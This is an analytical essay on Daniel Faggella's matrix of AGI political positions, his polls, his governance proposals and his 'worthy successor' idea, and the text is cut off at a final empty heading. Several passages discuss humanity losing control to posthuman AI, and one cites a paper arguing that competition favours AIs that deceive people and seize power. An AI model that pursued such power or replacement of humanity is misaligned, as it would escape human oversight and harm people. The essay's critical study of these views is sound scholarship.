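# Daniel Faggella's Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix: a map of positions on AGI

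## Faggella's questions about what should follow humanity

The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix (ITPM) is Daniel Faggella's three-by-three grid of positions on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The columns sort people by the future they want, from keeping humanity as it is to hoping for minds beyond it, and the rows sort them by the means they favour, from strict control to no regulation. Faggella founded Emerj, a firm that researches and publishes on the business uses of AI. He was presenting the matrix in public by early 2024 and had already raised similar questions in essays for Emerj's website.

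AGI means an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though researchers define the threshold differently. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, in a survey summarised in Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* Faggella is mainly interested in posthuman minds, which go well beyond human abilities and may be either artificial or enhanced human ones. One possible route to enhanced human minds is the brain-computer interface, a device that carries signals from the brain to a computer or from a computer to the brain. Today's devices are mostly medical, but Faggella has in mind later ones that would extend what a healthy person can think and feel.

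### Polls and interviews

According to Emerj's *Daniel Faggella*, a short biography, he became convinced at the end of 2012 that the next advances in intelligence and sentience would come from AI and neuroscience. He founded Emerj that year as TechEmergence. He ran it as chief executive and head of research from 2018 to 2025 and is now its strategic advisor, according to *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A*, a longer biography on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit that studies existential risks. Much of Emerj's work is introducing AI vendors to large companies and producing articles and podcasts for both. Faggella funded the firm partly by selling an online business that taught self-defence.

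The firm began polling researchers early. In *TechEmergence Surveys Experts on AI Risks* (2016), Faggella reported what more than 30 researchers, most of them with doctorates, considered the likeliest AI-related risk over the next 20 years and the next 100. For the next 20 years, 36 percent named automation and the economy, and 18 percent saw no risk. For the next 100, the largest group, 27 percent, named human mismanagement of AI. The group was so small that one person shifts a result by about three points, and the 36 percent that Faggella calls a majority is only a plurality. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, answered one of these early polls. Faggella told the podcaster John Koetsier in *After AGI with Dan Faggella* that Bengio then thought the risk not worth considering even over a hundred years. Bengio has since publicly changed his mind, and AI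 in Business (2024), Emerj's podcast, attributes the change to ChatGPT and similar systems.

For a later series, Emerj asked 32 researchers with doctorates about the singularity, a hypothetical point when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms society. Sixty-two percent expected it before 2100, and 21 percent thought it would probably never come. Emerj concedes that sceptics may ignore such questionnaires, which would skew the results. It also asked what would be left for people to do. *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* reports that 63 percent thought humans would still have a role, a third were highly uncertain, and one respondent was sure that humans would become irrelevant. Everyone who foresaw no role for humans, or thought it could go either way, also wanted international organisations to respond in some way. That group was only a dozen or so people,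 but Faggella has linked the questions of what becomes of humanity and who should govern the change in everything he has written since.

Faggella's interviews far outnumber his poll respondents. Koetsier puts them at nearly a thousand, with guests including heads of AI at HSBC and Raytheon. But they are weaker evidence of what the industry wants from AGI than their number suggests, because Faggella says most people in large companies, including those with doctorates and long experience of AI, do not want to discuss posthuman futures at all. His conversation with the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, for example, was about where AI fits into banking. He thinks most such people prefer to believe that in 25 years their children will still be bringing the grandchildren to the family lake house. The people he can place on the matrix therefore come mostly from a smaller group who already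 had some history of concern with AGI.

### The essay on long-term goals

The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are shared priorities such as ending poverty and hunger. In Emerj's *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Faggella observes that most of them aim to relieve suffering, which is hard to disagree with, but that they don't address where humanity should head once technology starts to alter the human condition. He illustrates this gap with several possible futures. People might spend most of their time in virtual worlds, connected through brain-computer interfaces. A superintelligence might run the economy and leave people free to pursue their own projects. A conscious machine intelligence might spread through the galaxy. Governments might ban brain augmentation everywhere and limit AI so that humans remain the most advanced intelligence on Earth for as long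 as possible. Or some nations might ban augmentation while others promote it, dividing the species. Faggella expects nations, parties and religious groups to fight over which future to pursue.

The SDGs essay is undated. Emerj lists it directly above a companion piece, *The International Governance of AI*, which suggests that the SDGs essay came later. The companion piece mentions Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, announced in July 2019. Faggella expects cognitive enhancement "in the next 20-40 years" in one piece and around 2040 to 2060 in the other, which suggests that he wrote them around 2020. He had published the SDGs essay by the spring of 2024, when his podcast was citing it.

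The first of his four starting assumptions is that much of humanity will become cognitively enhanced within those 20 to 40 years. The companion piece supports only a weaker forecast, that enhancement will be viable by then. A technology can be viable for decades without most people wanting it, affording it or being allowed to have it, and one of the essay's own scenarios is a worldwide ban.

He also assumes that humanity is reasonably likely to develop superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, within this century. In his firm's poll, 38 percent of the researchers did not expect the singularity before 2100. Of the full group, 17 percent gave a later date, and the rest of the 38 percent thought it would probably never come. Still, this assumption is the most cautious of the four claims and has held up best.

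The third assumption is that humanity, like every species before it, will either die out or turn into something else. Few biologists would dispute this on a scale of millions of years, but the fossil record gives no reason to expect the change this century or to think that people should help it along. Faggella partly addresses this in the companion piece by calling technology a sped-up evolution, which people can slow and guide but cannot stop. The analogy is open to question because nobody decides the course of natural selection, whereas laboratories, investors and governments decide whether to build a given machine, and they could decline. The history of species does not settle whether they could all decline, or for how long, because that depends on politics.

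The last assumption is that humanity is amoral and will turn to conflict whenever conflict serves its aims. In the companion piece, Faggella ties this to psychological egoism, the theory that people always act in what they take to be their own interest. Philosophers usually object that the theory is either false, because people sometimes sacrifice themselves for strangers, or empty, because a defender can redescribe any sacrifice as a hidden preference. Faggella does not need so strong a claim, because two governments that want only safety may still race each other if neither can check what the other is building.

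Faggella thinks these premises lead to the two questions that must ultimately concern humanity: "What is a beneficial transition beyond humanity?" and "How do we get there from here without destroying ourselves?" The first assumes that there should be a transition. Someone who rejects the third assumption, or accepts it only for the very distant future, has no reason to agree.

### Two global goals and the arms race

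Each question has a matching proposal. For the first, Faggella wants nations to agree on which scenarios are "probably beneficial" and which "probably detrimental", in the near term and the long term. The results, which he calls North Star goals, would be constellations of futures to steer towards or away from rather than a fixed destination. The companion piece proposes working backwards from the distant future, by agreeing first on ultimate values, then on scenarios 100 to 200 years out, then on scenarios 20 to 60 years out, and only then on the policies that today's governments would need. He expects joint planning to spare countries from repeating each other's experiments and to reduce conflict over matters such as gene-edited children.

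The second goal is transparency and steering. An international body would decide which kinds of AI and brain enhancement to explore and which to leave alone for now, and it would monitor companies and countries for compliance. Faggella cites domestic licensing, the imperfect monitoring of nuclear proliferation, and chemical weapons agreements as precedents. He admits that AI is harder to monitor than any of these, since no inspector can read the code on every computer, and he suggests monitoring proxies instead, without naming any. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because they are physical objects that a government can count. The American restrictions on exporting AI hardware to China, which he mentions in *Introducing 'The Trajectory'*, already limit access to such chips, though they serve one country's interests.

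The case for both goals rests on an argument about arms races. Whoever first controls AGI or radical enhancement may gain a lead that no rival can close, so every powerful state and company has a reason to get there first and to suspect the others of trying. Without a deliberate agreement they race, which leaves little time for care and raises the chance of war. Faggella argues in the companion piece that such a war, fought with AGI-era weapons, could end humanity. He concludes that only an overt international effort is likely to prevent it.

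The weakest step in the argument is from avoiding a race to agreeing on a future. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while disagreeing about nearly everything else, so states may be able to limit a dangerous technology without sharing a view of what should follow humanity. This matters because Faggella concedes that agreement on preferable futures is "probably impossible". He also concedes that unity may require a war first, that technology may advance too fast for any bureaucracy, and that monitoring may fail altogether. On monitoring, he refers to Bostrom's thought experiment about a devastating weapon that anyone could make with sand and a microwave oven. He allows that an ungoverned struggle might produce a more capable AI, one better able to survive and spread. It is also hard to get permanently selfish actors to submit to a common authority. Faggella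 answers that the institution must make this worthwhile for them by spreading the benefits widely and guarding against selfish motives directly.

Faggella also predicts how the debate over governance would go. States and companies with little chance of building strong AI would call for international oversight, oppose permanent seats for the strongest members, favour slower development and ask for a share of the research in the name of fairness. Those in the lead would resist oversight, want permanent seats like those on the UN Security Council, push for speed and argue that the most advanced work is most effective where it already is. The exception is that powerful companies that see regulation coming may embrace it early for political advantage.

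Some of this matches later events. Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry, because so many of the largest firms are American, and that lasting international governance may come only after a crisis. China fits less well. Chatham House counts it and the United States as the two dominant powers in AI, yet according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Xi Jinping used a 2026 conference in Shanghai to propose an international framework for governing AI. One could explain this by treating China as a runner-up, or by stretching the exception for companies to cover a state seeking advantage. But a forecast does not predict very much if it fits both support for governance and resistance to it from the same kind of country.

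### Accelerationists, doomers and the first appearance of the matrix

By the time Faggella presented the matrix, people who argued about AGI already had two simpler labels, "accelerationist" and "doomer." Accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible, with few restraints. "Doomer" is an often mocking label for people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Ananya Karanam points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that many of them research and build AI systems themselves. According to Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), almost everyone who engages with the topic without dismissing it is an accelerationist, a doomer, or some combination of the two.

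Faggella told Koetsier that the split misrepresents the range of opinion and sets people against each other before they have explained themselves. He said he wanted a guide for conversation, and that no one should treat a place on it as a permanent identity. In *Introducing 'The Trajectory'*, he goes further. He thinks whether to speed up or slow down is a minor disagreement compared with the question of what AI is for. For example, the people the Palladium essay calls honest extinctionists expect AGI to replace humans and would accelerate anyway. A scale of speed puts them beside an entrepreneur who wants fast AI to make people richer, though the two want opposite things for humanity. Someone like Faggella, who hopes for minds beyond the human but wants to approach them slowly, also has no clear place on that scale.

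Survey evidence partly supports the complaint about the two-camp picture. Karanam's team at University College London polled 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and found that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks, 33 percent saw the two as roughly equal, and 9 percent saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). Reasoning models arrived after the poll, so the proportions may have changed. The third who saw benefits and risks as roughly equal are hard to place in either camp. But the team asked what researchers expect, and the answers don't show which camp someone belongs to, since a person can expect great benefits from AI and still want it tightly regulated.

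The matrix replaces the single scale with two. Faggella described them to Koetsier as "where you hope we land" and "how we wanna get there", which is close to the wording of the two questions in the SDGs essay. He does not say in either place that the matrix grew out of the essay, but that is a fairly safe inference. The notes to his podcast recommend the two together. The important difference is that the essay takes a transition beyond humanity for granted and argues for governing it internationally, while the matrix includes refusing any such transition as one of three possible destinations and rejecting regulation as one of three possible routes. People who reject the essay's basic premise can therefore still place themselves on the matrix.

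The matrix was certainly public by mid-March 2024, but the exact date of its first publication is uncertain. Faggella spoke about it at the Beneficial General Intelligence summit in Panama City, BGI24, and the hosts of the London Futurists podcast, who had been in the audience, described its two dimensions in an episode that Metacast's *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella* (2024) dates to 15 March 2024. Six days earlier, Faggella's own new podcast had opened with an interview with Bengio. The notes to that episode of The Trajectory (2024) link to a page about the matrix, though the link may have been added later. The matrix may also be older. The Trajectory's *Dan Hendrycks* (2024), an interview with the director of the Center for AI Safety, came out in June 2024, but Faggella had recorded it in October 2023. Its notes list the matrix among the resources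 mentioned in the episode, so if he brought it up during the recording, it existed by autumn 2023.

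## The nine positions on the matrix, as presented in 2024

Shortly after the Panama summit, Faggella explained the matrix on Koetsier's technology podcast, with the grid on screen. He labels the columns 1 to 3 from left to right and the rows A to C from top to bottom, so A1 is the top left corner and C3 is the bottom right.

### Columns, rows and cells

People in column 1, preservation, don't want anyone to create anything that comes close to surpassing humanity. They would ban strong AI and brain-computer interfaces outright, which Faggella compares to the rules against human cloning. He does not say how the ban would treat today's medical implants, and a real law would need to distinguish restoring an ability from adding one.

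People in column 2, progression, believe something is special about humanity. They are open to cognitive enhancement and even to strong AI, mostly as a tool for learning and exploring the galaxy, as long as these remain grounded in human identity, culture and values. Faggella remarks in passing that it is debatable whether humanity has a common identity or set of values.

People in column 3, ascension, hope that intelligence will develop well past humanity. Faggella supports this by extrapolating from evolution. Humans descend from fish, and before that from something like amino acids, and a person's life is far richer than anything an amino acid has. He presumes that there is as much richness above the human level as below it. But a machine could be far more capable than any person and experience nothing, in which case the richness would end with us. Faggella seems aware of this problem,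 since he suggests later in the interview that work on brain interfaces might help make a future intelligence conscious.

Row A, controlled, means very tight national and international regulation of AI and brain technology. Faggella says this need not be authoritarian, though he names authoritarianism as its risk. Koetsier calls A1 "authoritarian conservative", which obscures that distinction. Row B, collaborative, is roughly the world in 2024, in which countries sign treaties and coordinate through the UN and bodies such as the OECD, which sets policy standards for mostly wealthy countries. Row C, open, means no regulation. Anyone may build any kind of AI or brain interface and publish the code, and supporters think government intervention would only do damage.

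In the interview Faggella defined the rows and columns and discussed only a few of the cells. The rest follow from combining the definitions.

| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Controlled** | Governments ban posthuman AI and brain enhancement everywhere and enforce the ban strictly. | Governments license strong AI and enhancement, allow what serves people and stop whatever might outgrow them. | A strong authority oversees the creation of posthuman minds and decides who may build them and how. |
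| **B. Collaborative** | Countries agree by treaty not to go beyond present humanity and hold each other to it through international bodies. | Countries develop strong AI and enhancement for human benefit, under shared standards and agreements. | Countries coordinate on the way to posthuman minds, so that a race does not decide what those minds are like. |
| **C. Open** | Humanity stays as it is without any regulation, because people choose not to build or buy the technology. | Anyone may build and share enhancements and strong AI, and people use them for human ends. | Anyone may build posthuman minds of any kind, and no authority can hold them back. |

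Five of the nine cells lie in the middle row or the middle column. A two-by-two grid would leave these out, so a person who wanted powerful AI and sharper human minds, but no successor to humanity, would have to choose between keeping humanity as it is and replacing it. A person who trusted treaties would have to choose between strict control and none.

### Faggella's own position

Faggella meant the grid to start conversations. He asks anyone who picks a cell which facts about the world, and which understanding of them, led them there. He told Koetsier that this lets people work out why they disagree about open source instead of calling each other stupid. When he announced his podcast, he had made a similar complaint about startup founders who call any attempt at regulation anti-capitalist and policymakers who say founders care only about profit.

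Faggella himself leans towards B3. He regards the flowering of intelligence beyond humanity as the great moral good, which puts him in column 3. He also thinks that running the first thing that resembles strong AI on a huge number of chips will not automatically produce a worthy successor, his term for a posthuman intelligence good enough to take over the future. He wants coordination and forethought to avoid a reckless race, which keeps him out of row C.

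If one of these beliefs changed, his cell would probably change too. If he became convinced that any sufficiently intelligent machine would be good, he would have much less reason to want treaties and might move down to C3. He would move left if he came to agree with his friend Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who gives no weight to posthuman value.

B3 still doesn't fully describe what Faggella wants. He told Koetsier that it may make sense to stay around B2 for a while and that he is not trying to rush to B3. Each cell gives a destination and a method but no date. One person at B3 might want posthuman minds by 2040 and another might want to wait five hundred years, and they would disagree about almost every AI policy of their lifetimes. The patient one would usually side with people at B2. The two positions already overlap on the matrix, since Faggella puts Bengio at B2 even though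 Bengio is open to a gradual ascension in the end. Faggella's position could be written as a path from B2 to B3, but it would also need a condition for moving on, and in the interview he says only that much more work has to come first.

Column 3 also leaves open what happens to the people alive when posthuman minds arrive. Koetsier asked Faggella whether he would upload himself or have a brain implant. Faggella said he would love to take part in what came next but doubted he would be of any use to it, much as people see no use in letting goldfinches set criminal law. The most he hopes for is charity, in which an uploaded person might experience a trillion years of bliss in perhaps six hours of Earth time, on computing hardware the size of a sugar cube, until the greater intelligence found a more productive use for it. Another person at B3 might insist that ordinary human life continue on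 Earth for as long as people want it, and would probably consider Faggella's version a disaster.

### Objections to the design

Faggella concedes that preservation tends to pull people towards control, because he thinks it is very hard to stop AI and brain interfaces from advancing without a strong mechanism. The two axes are therefore not independent. That is a minor fault by itself, since correlated measures can both be useful, as height and weight are. The bigger problem is that Faggella describes column 1 partly in terms of hard rules and international law, which are methods, when the columns should contain only destinations. C1 is nearly empty as a result. To hold it, a person would have to expect the technology to fail on its own, expect everyone to refuse it voluntarily, or distrust governments so much that even a ban seemed worse than the technology.

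The pull toward rules is weaker on the other side of the grid. Preservation requires every laboratory to comply, but a single laboratory could be enough to create posthuman minds. Someone who would welcome any such mind therefore hardly needs rules, while someone who would welcome only a certain kind, as Faggella would, needs them almost as much as a preservationist does. Both belong in column 3, so the grid doesn't show which successors a person would accept, even though this strongly influences which row they choose.

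The border between rows A and B is also unclear, because tight international governance usually takes the form of a treaty. In the SDGs essay that Emerj published, Faggella called for international steering and monitoring, which he described as an entirely new level of governance. By the definitions he gave Koetsier, that sounds more like row A than row B, which relies on existing institutions and is where he places himself. He may have softened his view by 2024, or he may use "collaborative" for anything that countries agree to freely.

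Row C combines opposition to regulation with support for open-source release, though people often hold one position without the other. For example, a company that lobbies against every AI law but keeps its models as trade secrets does not fit any of the three rows.

The grid also leaves out how likely a person thinks disaster is. One person might be at A1 because they expect AGI to kill everyone. Another might think AGI would probably be safe but object to anything that displaces humanity. Good evidence that AGI was safe could move the first person several cells and leave the second where they were. Faggella could fairly reply that his follow-up question draws out people's estimates of the danger. That works in a conversation, but a pollster who recorded only the cells might wrongly conclude that people who fear the same disaster also share an ideal.

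Faggella's purpose is a weaker answer to the objection that the grid omits who holds control. A Chinese official and an American official could both be at A2, each wanting their own government to control strong AI for the benefit of people, and still be rivals in the arms race he fears. If he asked them why they favoured control, both might truthfully say that they were worried about safety. To uncover their disagreement, he would also have to ask who should be in charge.

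### The up-wing and the down-wing

The matrix is one of several attempts to describe the politics of technology without relying on left and right. The futurist FM-2030, born Fereydoon Esfandiary, proposed an older one with a single vertical axis in a 1973 manifesto. He called people "up-wingers" if they accepted no human limitation as permanent, and he counted all conventional politics, left and right, as "down". According to *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (Thomas, 2025), Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later turned this into a present-day dispute between a "proactionary" side keen on new technology and a "precautionary" side concerned with the environment.

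The political scientist Dan Zimmer, in *A New Political Compass*, gives the axis a different basis. People on his Up side see life chiefly as information processing, which can be improved and can spread beyond biology and Earth. Those on the Down side see life as a complex system that people should help to keep in balance. He calls the Down side posthumanist, by which he means that it gives humans no special standing among living things. The term does not refer to posthuman minds here.

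Zimmer divides the axis into seven steps and gives examples of each. He puts effective accelerationism at Far Up. Thomas describes the movement's manifesto as calling for a headlong rush to AGI without oversight or regulation. One step below, Zimmer puts mainstream transhumanism and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. On the matrix, effective accelerationism belongs in row C and the institute in row A or B, so the matrix is clearly a better guide than Zimmer's axis to how they would respond to an AI bill.

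But Zimmer's scale includes urgency and the losses a person would accept, which the matrix lacks. His Far Up position is to reach technological transcendence "at whatever human cost as soon as possible". The drawback is that he ranks goal, speed and accepted losses together, so a patient person with the same goal could end up on a different step. The scale also has room for people whose main concern is the rest of nature. At Far Down he lists the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which hopes that people will stop having children so that the natural world can recover. Its members want neither posthuman minds nor the survival of present humanity, so none of Faggella's columns suits them.

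The matrix also covers people whom Zimmer leaves out. He restricts his axis to those who have shifted their loyalty from humanity to life as a whole, so it excludes anyone in column 1 who simply wants human beings to carry on as they are, as well as much of column 2.

Thomas, who sympathises with the Down side, concludes that its members should refuse to treat up and down as the political poles of the future. He thinks people will still have to argue about power, justice and equality, and that the future is not a choice between technical progress and giving technology up. Part of this criticism does not apply to the matrix, because progression lies between its two extremes, but the part about power still does. Thomas points out that hopes of radically enhancing humanity have attracted the socialist scientists J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal, the libertarian followers of Max More, and social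 democrats such as James Hughes. The rows would separate the libertarians from the others by how much regulation they accept. But a socialist and a libertarian would also argue about who should own the machines and who should receive the wealth they create, and the matrix does not cover either question.

### The Paris Call as an example

Faggella designed the matrix for people, but one can also try it on a political declaration, such as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency published on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The placement that follows is this report's interpretation, not Faggella's or the signatories'.

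The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government released on Government.nl, falls fairly clearly in row B, towards the permissive end. The signatories argue that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. They promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. The signatories' wish for AI to be "widely available to all" doesn't necessarily place them in row C, because a company can sell access to everybody without publishing its model.

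In Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, says that participants in talks in Paris supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster incident alerts and accountability for developers. The plan would need only a small change to start looking like row A, such as letting governments block any model that failed its assessment.

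The column is less certain. The signatories describe AI as a driver of economic, scientific and social progress for their nations. That treats it as a tool for human societies, which fits column 2, so B2 is the best match. But their stated ambition is to lay the foundations for safe adoption, which people with very different hopes for the distant future can support. A preservationist might want today's systems to be safe and no stronger ones to follow. Faggella might see the declaration as part of the period around B2 that he wants before B3. OpenAI, which says it aims to build AGI, signed alongside governments that may have no such ambition.

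The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Their absence does not change the cell, but it matters a great deal for the arms race, because the declaration does not bind the two countries most likely to run one.

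## From the matrix to the worthy successor, 2024 to 2026

Between March and June 2024, Faggella released a series of five interviews, "AGI Destinations", on The Trajectory. His guests were Bengio, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, Dileep George of Google DeepMind, and Hendrycks. The notes to all five interviews list the matrix as a resource, according to The Trajectory's episode list.

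The podcast has three standing questions. Two resemble the axes of the matrix: what kind of posthuman future people should move towards, and what they should do about it. The third, which the matrix does not cover, is who the power players in AGI are and what incentives they have.

### What the guests wanted

Faggella gave each interview a title that sums up the guest's main concern. Tallinn, who became rich through Kazaa and Skype and has long funded AI safety work, argued for a pause before anyone creates AGI. Goertzel, the chief executive of SingularityNET and lead organiser of the Panama summit, warned that regulating AGI may do more harm than good. George wanted strong AI to remain a tool rather than become a successor. Hendrycks talked about avoiding an arms race.

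None of these positions corresponds to a single cell of the matrix. People may want a pause either to prevent posthuman minds from ever existing or to allow time to build better ones. Someone who doubts regulation may belong in row C, but may instead prefer voluntary agreements between countries, which would fit row B. Someone who wants AI to stay a tool has ruled out an artificial successor, but may still welcome radically enhanced human brains. That person may also want either a treaty or a world authority to enforce the limit on AI.

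The notes to Hendrycks's episode link to his paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AIs that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. Faggella also reasons from evolution, but he mostly finds hope in it, because evolution produced human life from far simpler life. They can still agree that a race is dangerous. Hendrycks fears that humanity would lose control of its future, and Faggella also fears that a race would produce a poor successor.

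### Where Faggella puts Bengio and Yampolskiy

In his interview with Koetsier, Faggella also placed Bengio and Yampolskiy on the grid. He chose their cells himself, based on what they had told him over the years.

He put Bengio "pretty squarely" in B2. By his account, Bengio thinks nobody can assume that the first AI to come out of a race will grow into something of great value, and that people should have sympathy for the humans and other life that exist today. Bengio wants to keep a core of human values. He sees humans as part of nature and is open to something eventually going beyond them, but much more gradually. Bengio naturally leans towards openness in all technology, but he moved up to coordination because he thinks releasing very powerful AI as open source could go badly wrong.

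Bengio's writing supports what Faggella says about openness. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he had never questioned whether some knowledge could be dangerous, or whether some code should be kept out of general circulation. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. He told Faggella that he had not worried earlier because the systems he worked on looked so stupid up close that he could not imagine one taking off, and because he resisted the thought that his life's work might help to end humanity. So he changed his mind mainly about how capable and dangerous AI could become, which can move a person up a row on the matrix without affecting their column.

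Faggella puts Yampolskiy at the edge of A1, either just short of the border with A2 or "a millimeter past" it. Yampolskiy believes that technology well beyond human level would destroy humanity, and that only strict control can keep AI from becoming more than a tool. He is presumably on the border because column 2 also treats strong AI mostly as a tool, so his column depends on how powerful a tool he would permit.

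Yampolskiy's other reason, as Faggella describes it, is that he finds the real continuation of value in his children and his own consciousness. A being as far above people as people are above earthworms, with vastly richer experiences, would not count for him because it would not be human. Faggella rejects this view. The two would still disagree if researchers proved that posthuman minds would leave people unharmed. Yampolskiy could worry less about control, but he would still have no reason to want such minds to exist.

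Faggella can place few of the AI leaders at the large companies he covers on the matrix, because most of them avoid the question. He told Koetsier that some may honestly think it is science fiction, since the world has not changed so radically in their lifetimes. He thought ChatGPT had shocked them a little, but that it would take a bigger shock to change their minds.

He later gave a different description of the companies that build the most advanced models. Tangermann, in *Perchance to Dream*, quotes him as saying that people at the big labs know AGI is "likely to end humanity" and don't talk about it. This is too sweeping, because in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement from Hendrycks's centre that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Faggella has a better case if he means that they seldom discuss what, if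 anything, should come after humanity.

### What makes a successor worthy

Faggella was already using the idea of a worthy successor when he presented the matrix. He discussed criteria for one on the London Futurists podcast in March 2024. *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor*, by the podcast's hosts, Wood and Chace, links to both the matrix and his essay "A Worthy Successor". Faggella uses "political singularity" to mean the moment when the public realises that the most important political question is whether, and under what conditions, humanity should create an AI with godlike powers. The matrix sorts possible answers to that question, including Faggella's own, which he partly sets out in the essay.

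Faggella has defined "worthy successor" in two ways. Sutner and Ajao, who host a podcast for the technology publisher TechTarget, quote him describing an entity that surpasses all of humanity in intelligence, capability and staying power, and "(subsequently)" in moral value. In a WIRED report on a symposium he held in 2025, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, he describes it as an intelligence so powerful and wise that a person would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself".

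The same machine can qualify under one of these definitions and fail under another. The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from capability and the ability to survive, so an AI would more or less qualify by being powerful enough. If the test is what a person would gladly prefer, that person could reject even a supremely capable AI.

Faggella links power to value through potentia, Latin for "power", an idea he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Spinoza held that each thing strives to go on existing and that its power to act is closely tied to this striving. Faggella uses the word for all the abilities by which living things persist, such as sight, flight, language and reasoning. Life began with few of these and has acquired many more, and he wants the range to keep growing. On this view, humanity matters partly as a stage in that growth, and stopping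 at the powers humans happen to have would be a mistake.

Faggella requires more of a worthy successor than potentia, because a machine could have enormous power and feel nothing. *Who Inherits the Future?*, an episode of the podcast *Am I?* featuring him, gives consciousness and creativity as his "twin pillars of value". An AI that spread through the galaxy and outlasted every rival without experiencing anything would not qualify, and Faggella warns that it could extinguish experience in the cosmos. Nor would an AI that felt the same contentment forever and never created anything new.

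Someone in column 3 can therefore want ascension and still oppose a particular AI, or every AI anyone knows how to build. The columns leave out this further test of whether a particular AI would be a worthy successor.

The criteria also help to explain why Faggella wants coordination. Consciousness might be useless for winning a race, or even a disadvantage if it takes computing power that a rival uses for something else. Competition would then favour machines that survive well but experience nothing, and power would grow without consciousness, although he values both.

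But it is unclear how anyone would apply the consciousness test. In the comments on *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, a blog post by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy asks how anyone could measure consciousness. She points out that people judge their friends to be conscious from their behavior, without knowing anything about the physics of their brains. Judging by behavior works tolerably well among humans, but less well for an AI that has learned from human writing how a conscious being talks. A persuasive machine might also make people "gladly prefer" it even if it isn't worthy.

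### The expectation that humanity will fade out

Faggella's interest in successors rests on his prediction that if AGI arrives, humanity will most likely be "attenuated" before long. He told Sutner and Ajao that "we would fade out". He cares about whether this happens in a friendly way or a bad one. He doubts that people will have much control over it, but thinks they could try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out". In his view, a good outcome would keep "the torch of life" alive in a posthuman intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps reach other dimensions.

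For this to happen, AGI must lead to minds far beyond the human, people must lose control of those minds, and the minds must have no lasting reason to keep humanity going. Faggella supports the first condition by extrapolating from evolution, which shows at most that greater minds are possible. He largely assumes the other two. A great difference in intelligence makes loss of control plausible, but it does not show that nobody could design a powerful AI to go on caring about people. He also assumes that the change would follow soon after AGI.

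His remarks about control are also in tension. To arrange a good exit, people would need enough influence to decide what kind of mind comes after them. With that much influence, they may also be able to keep AI a tool, as George wants, or avoid building a successor at all. Faggella's position depends on people being able to choose their successor but not being able to avoid having one. That is possible, for instance if governments can delay a race for a few decades but not forever. He would have to argue for it, though.

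"Fade out" could also mean different things. People might die out, have fewer and fewer children over centuries, or gradually enhance themselves until nobody resembles a present-day human. Many who would fight the first might accept the last, and Yampolskiy, who cares about his bloodline, might object to all three.

### How the essay took over from the matrix

In July 2024 Faggella started another series, "Worthy Successor", with Bostrom as the first guest. The notes to that episode still link to the matrix but not to the essay. However, they have the same three links as the notes to the Hendrycks episode, including one to Hendrycks's own paper, so someone may have copied them. The podcast's descriptions have been mixed up before. Aaronson's episode description gave him another guest's credentials, and Faggella had it corrected after a reader of Aaronson's blog noticed. The link to the matrix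 is therefore weak evidence that Faggella and Bostrom discussed it.

From the next episode on, the notes refer to the essay, including those for Richard Sutton and Anders Sandberg in August 2024, Aaronson in September, and Jeff Hawkins and Joscha Bach in October. Faggella billed Bach's episode as the last of the series, but he resumed it in March 2025 with the biologist Michael Levin. By spring 2026, his episode list had reached number 26, a return visit by Goertzel.

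The matrix does not reappear in the April 2025 show notes for Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher. It is also missing from the notes for *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, with Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, and *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, with the cosmologist Martin Rees. Faggella links to the essay instead in all three. According to The Trajectory, he does the same for a later guest, the cosmologist Brian Swimme. He may still bring up the matrix in conversation, since the notes list only what he chose to link.

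Questions about method moved to a separate series, "AGI Governance", which began in November 2024. Faggella asks guests how important governance is now on a scale of 1 to 10, what it should attempt, what it might look like in practice, and what innovators and regulators should do. The early notes link to his older essay on international governance. Together, the two series cover both axes of the matrix, but mostly with different guests. This gives each subject more time, but most guests don't have to explain both what successor they want and what rules would bring it about.

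The range of acceptable futures also narrowed, at least at Faggella's events. In his invitation to the 2025 symposium, as reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he wrote that the focus was on the posthuman transition and "Not on AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity," though the matrix has a column for people who want AI as a tool. In January 2026, Wright (2026) interviewed Faggella in *AI After Us*. They discussed whether he was a successionist, someone who thinks AI replacing humanity could be a good outcome worth aiming at. They also discussed which kinds of succession to avoid, which fits his view that most possible successors would not be worthy.

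### Guests who disagree about succession

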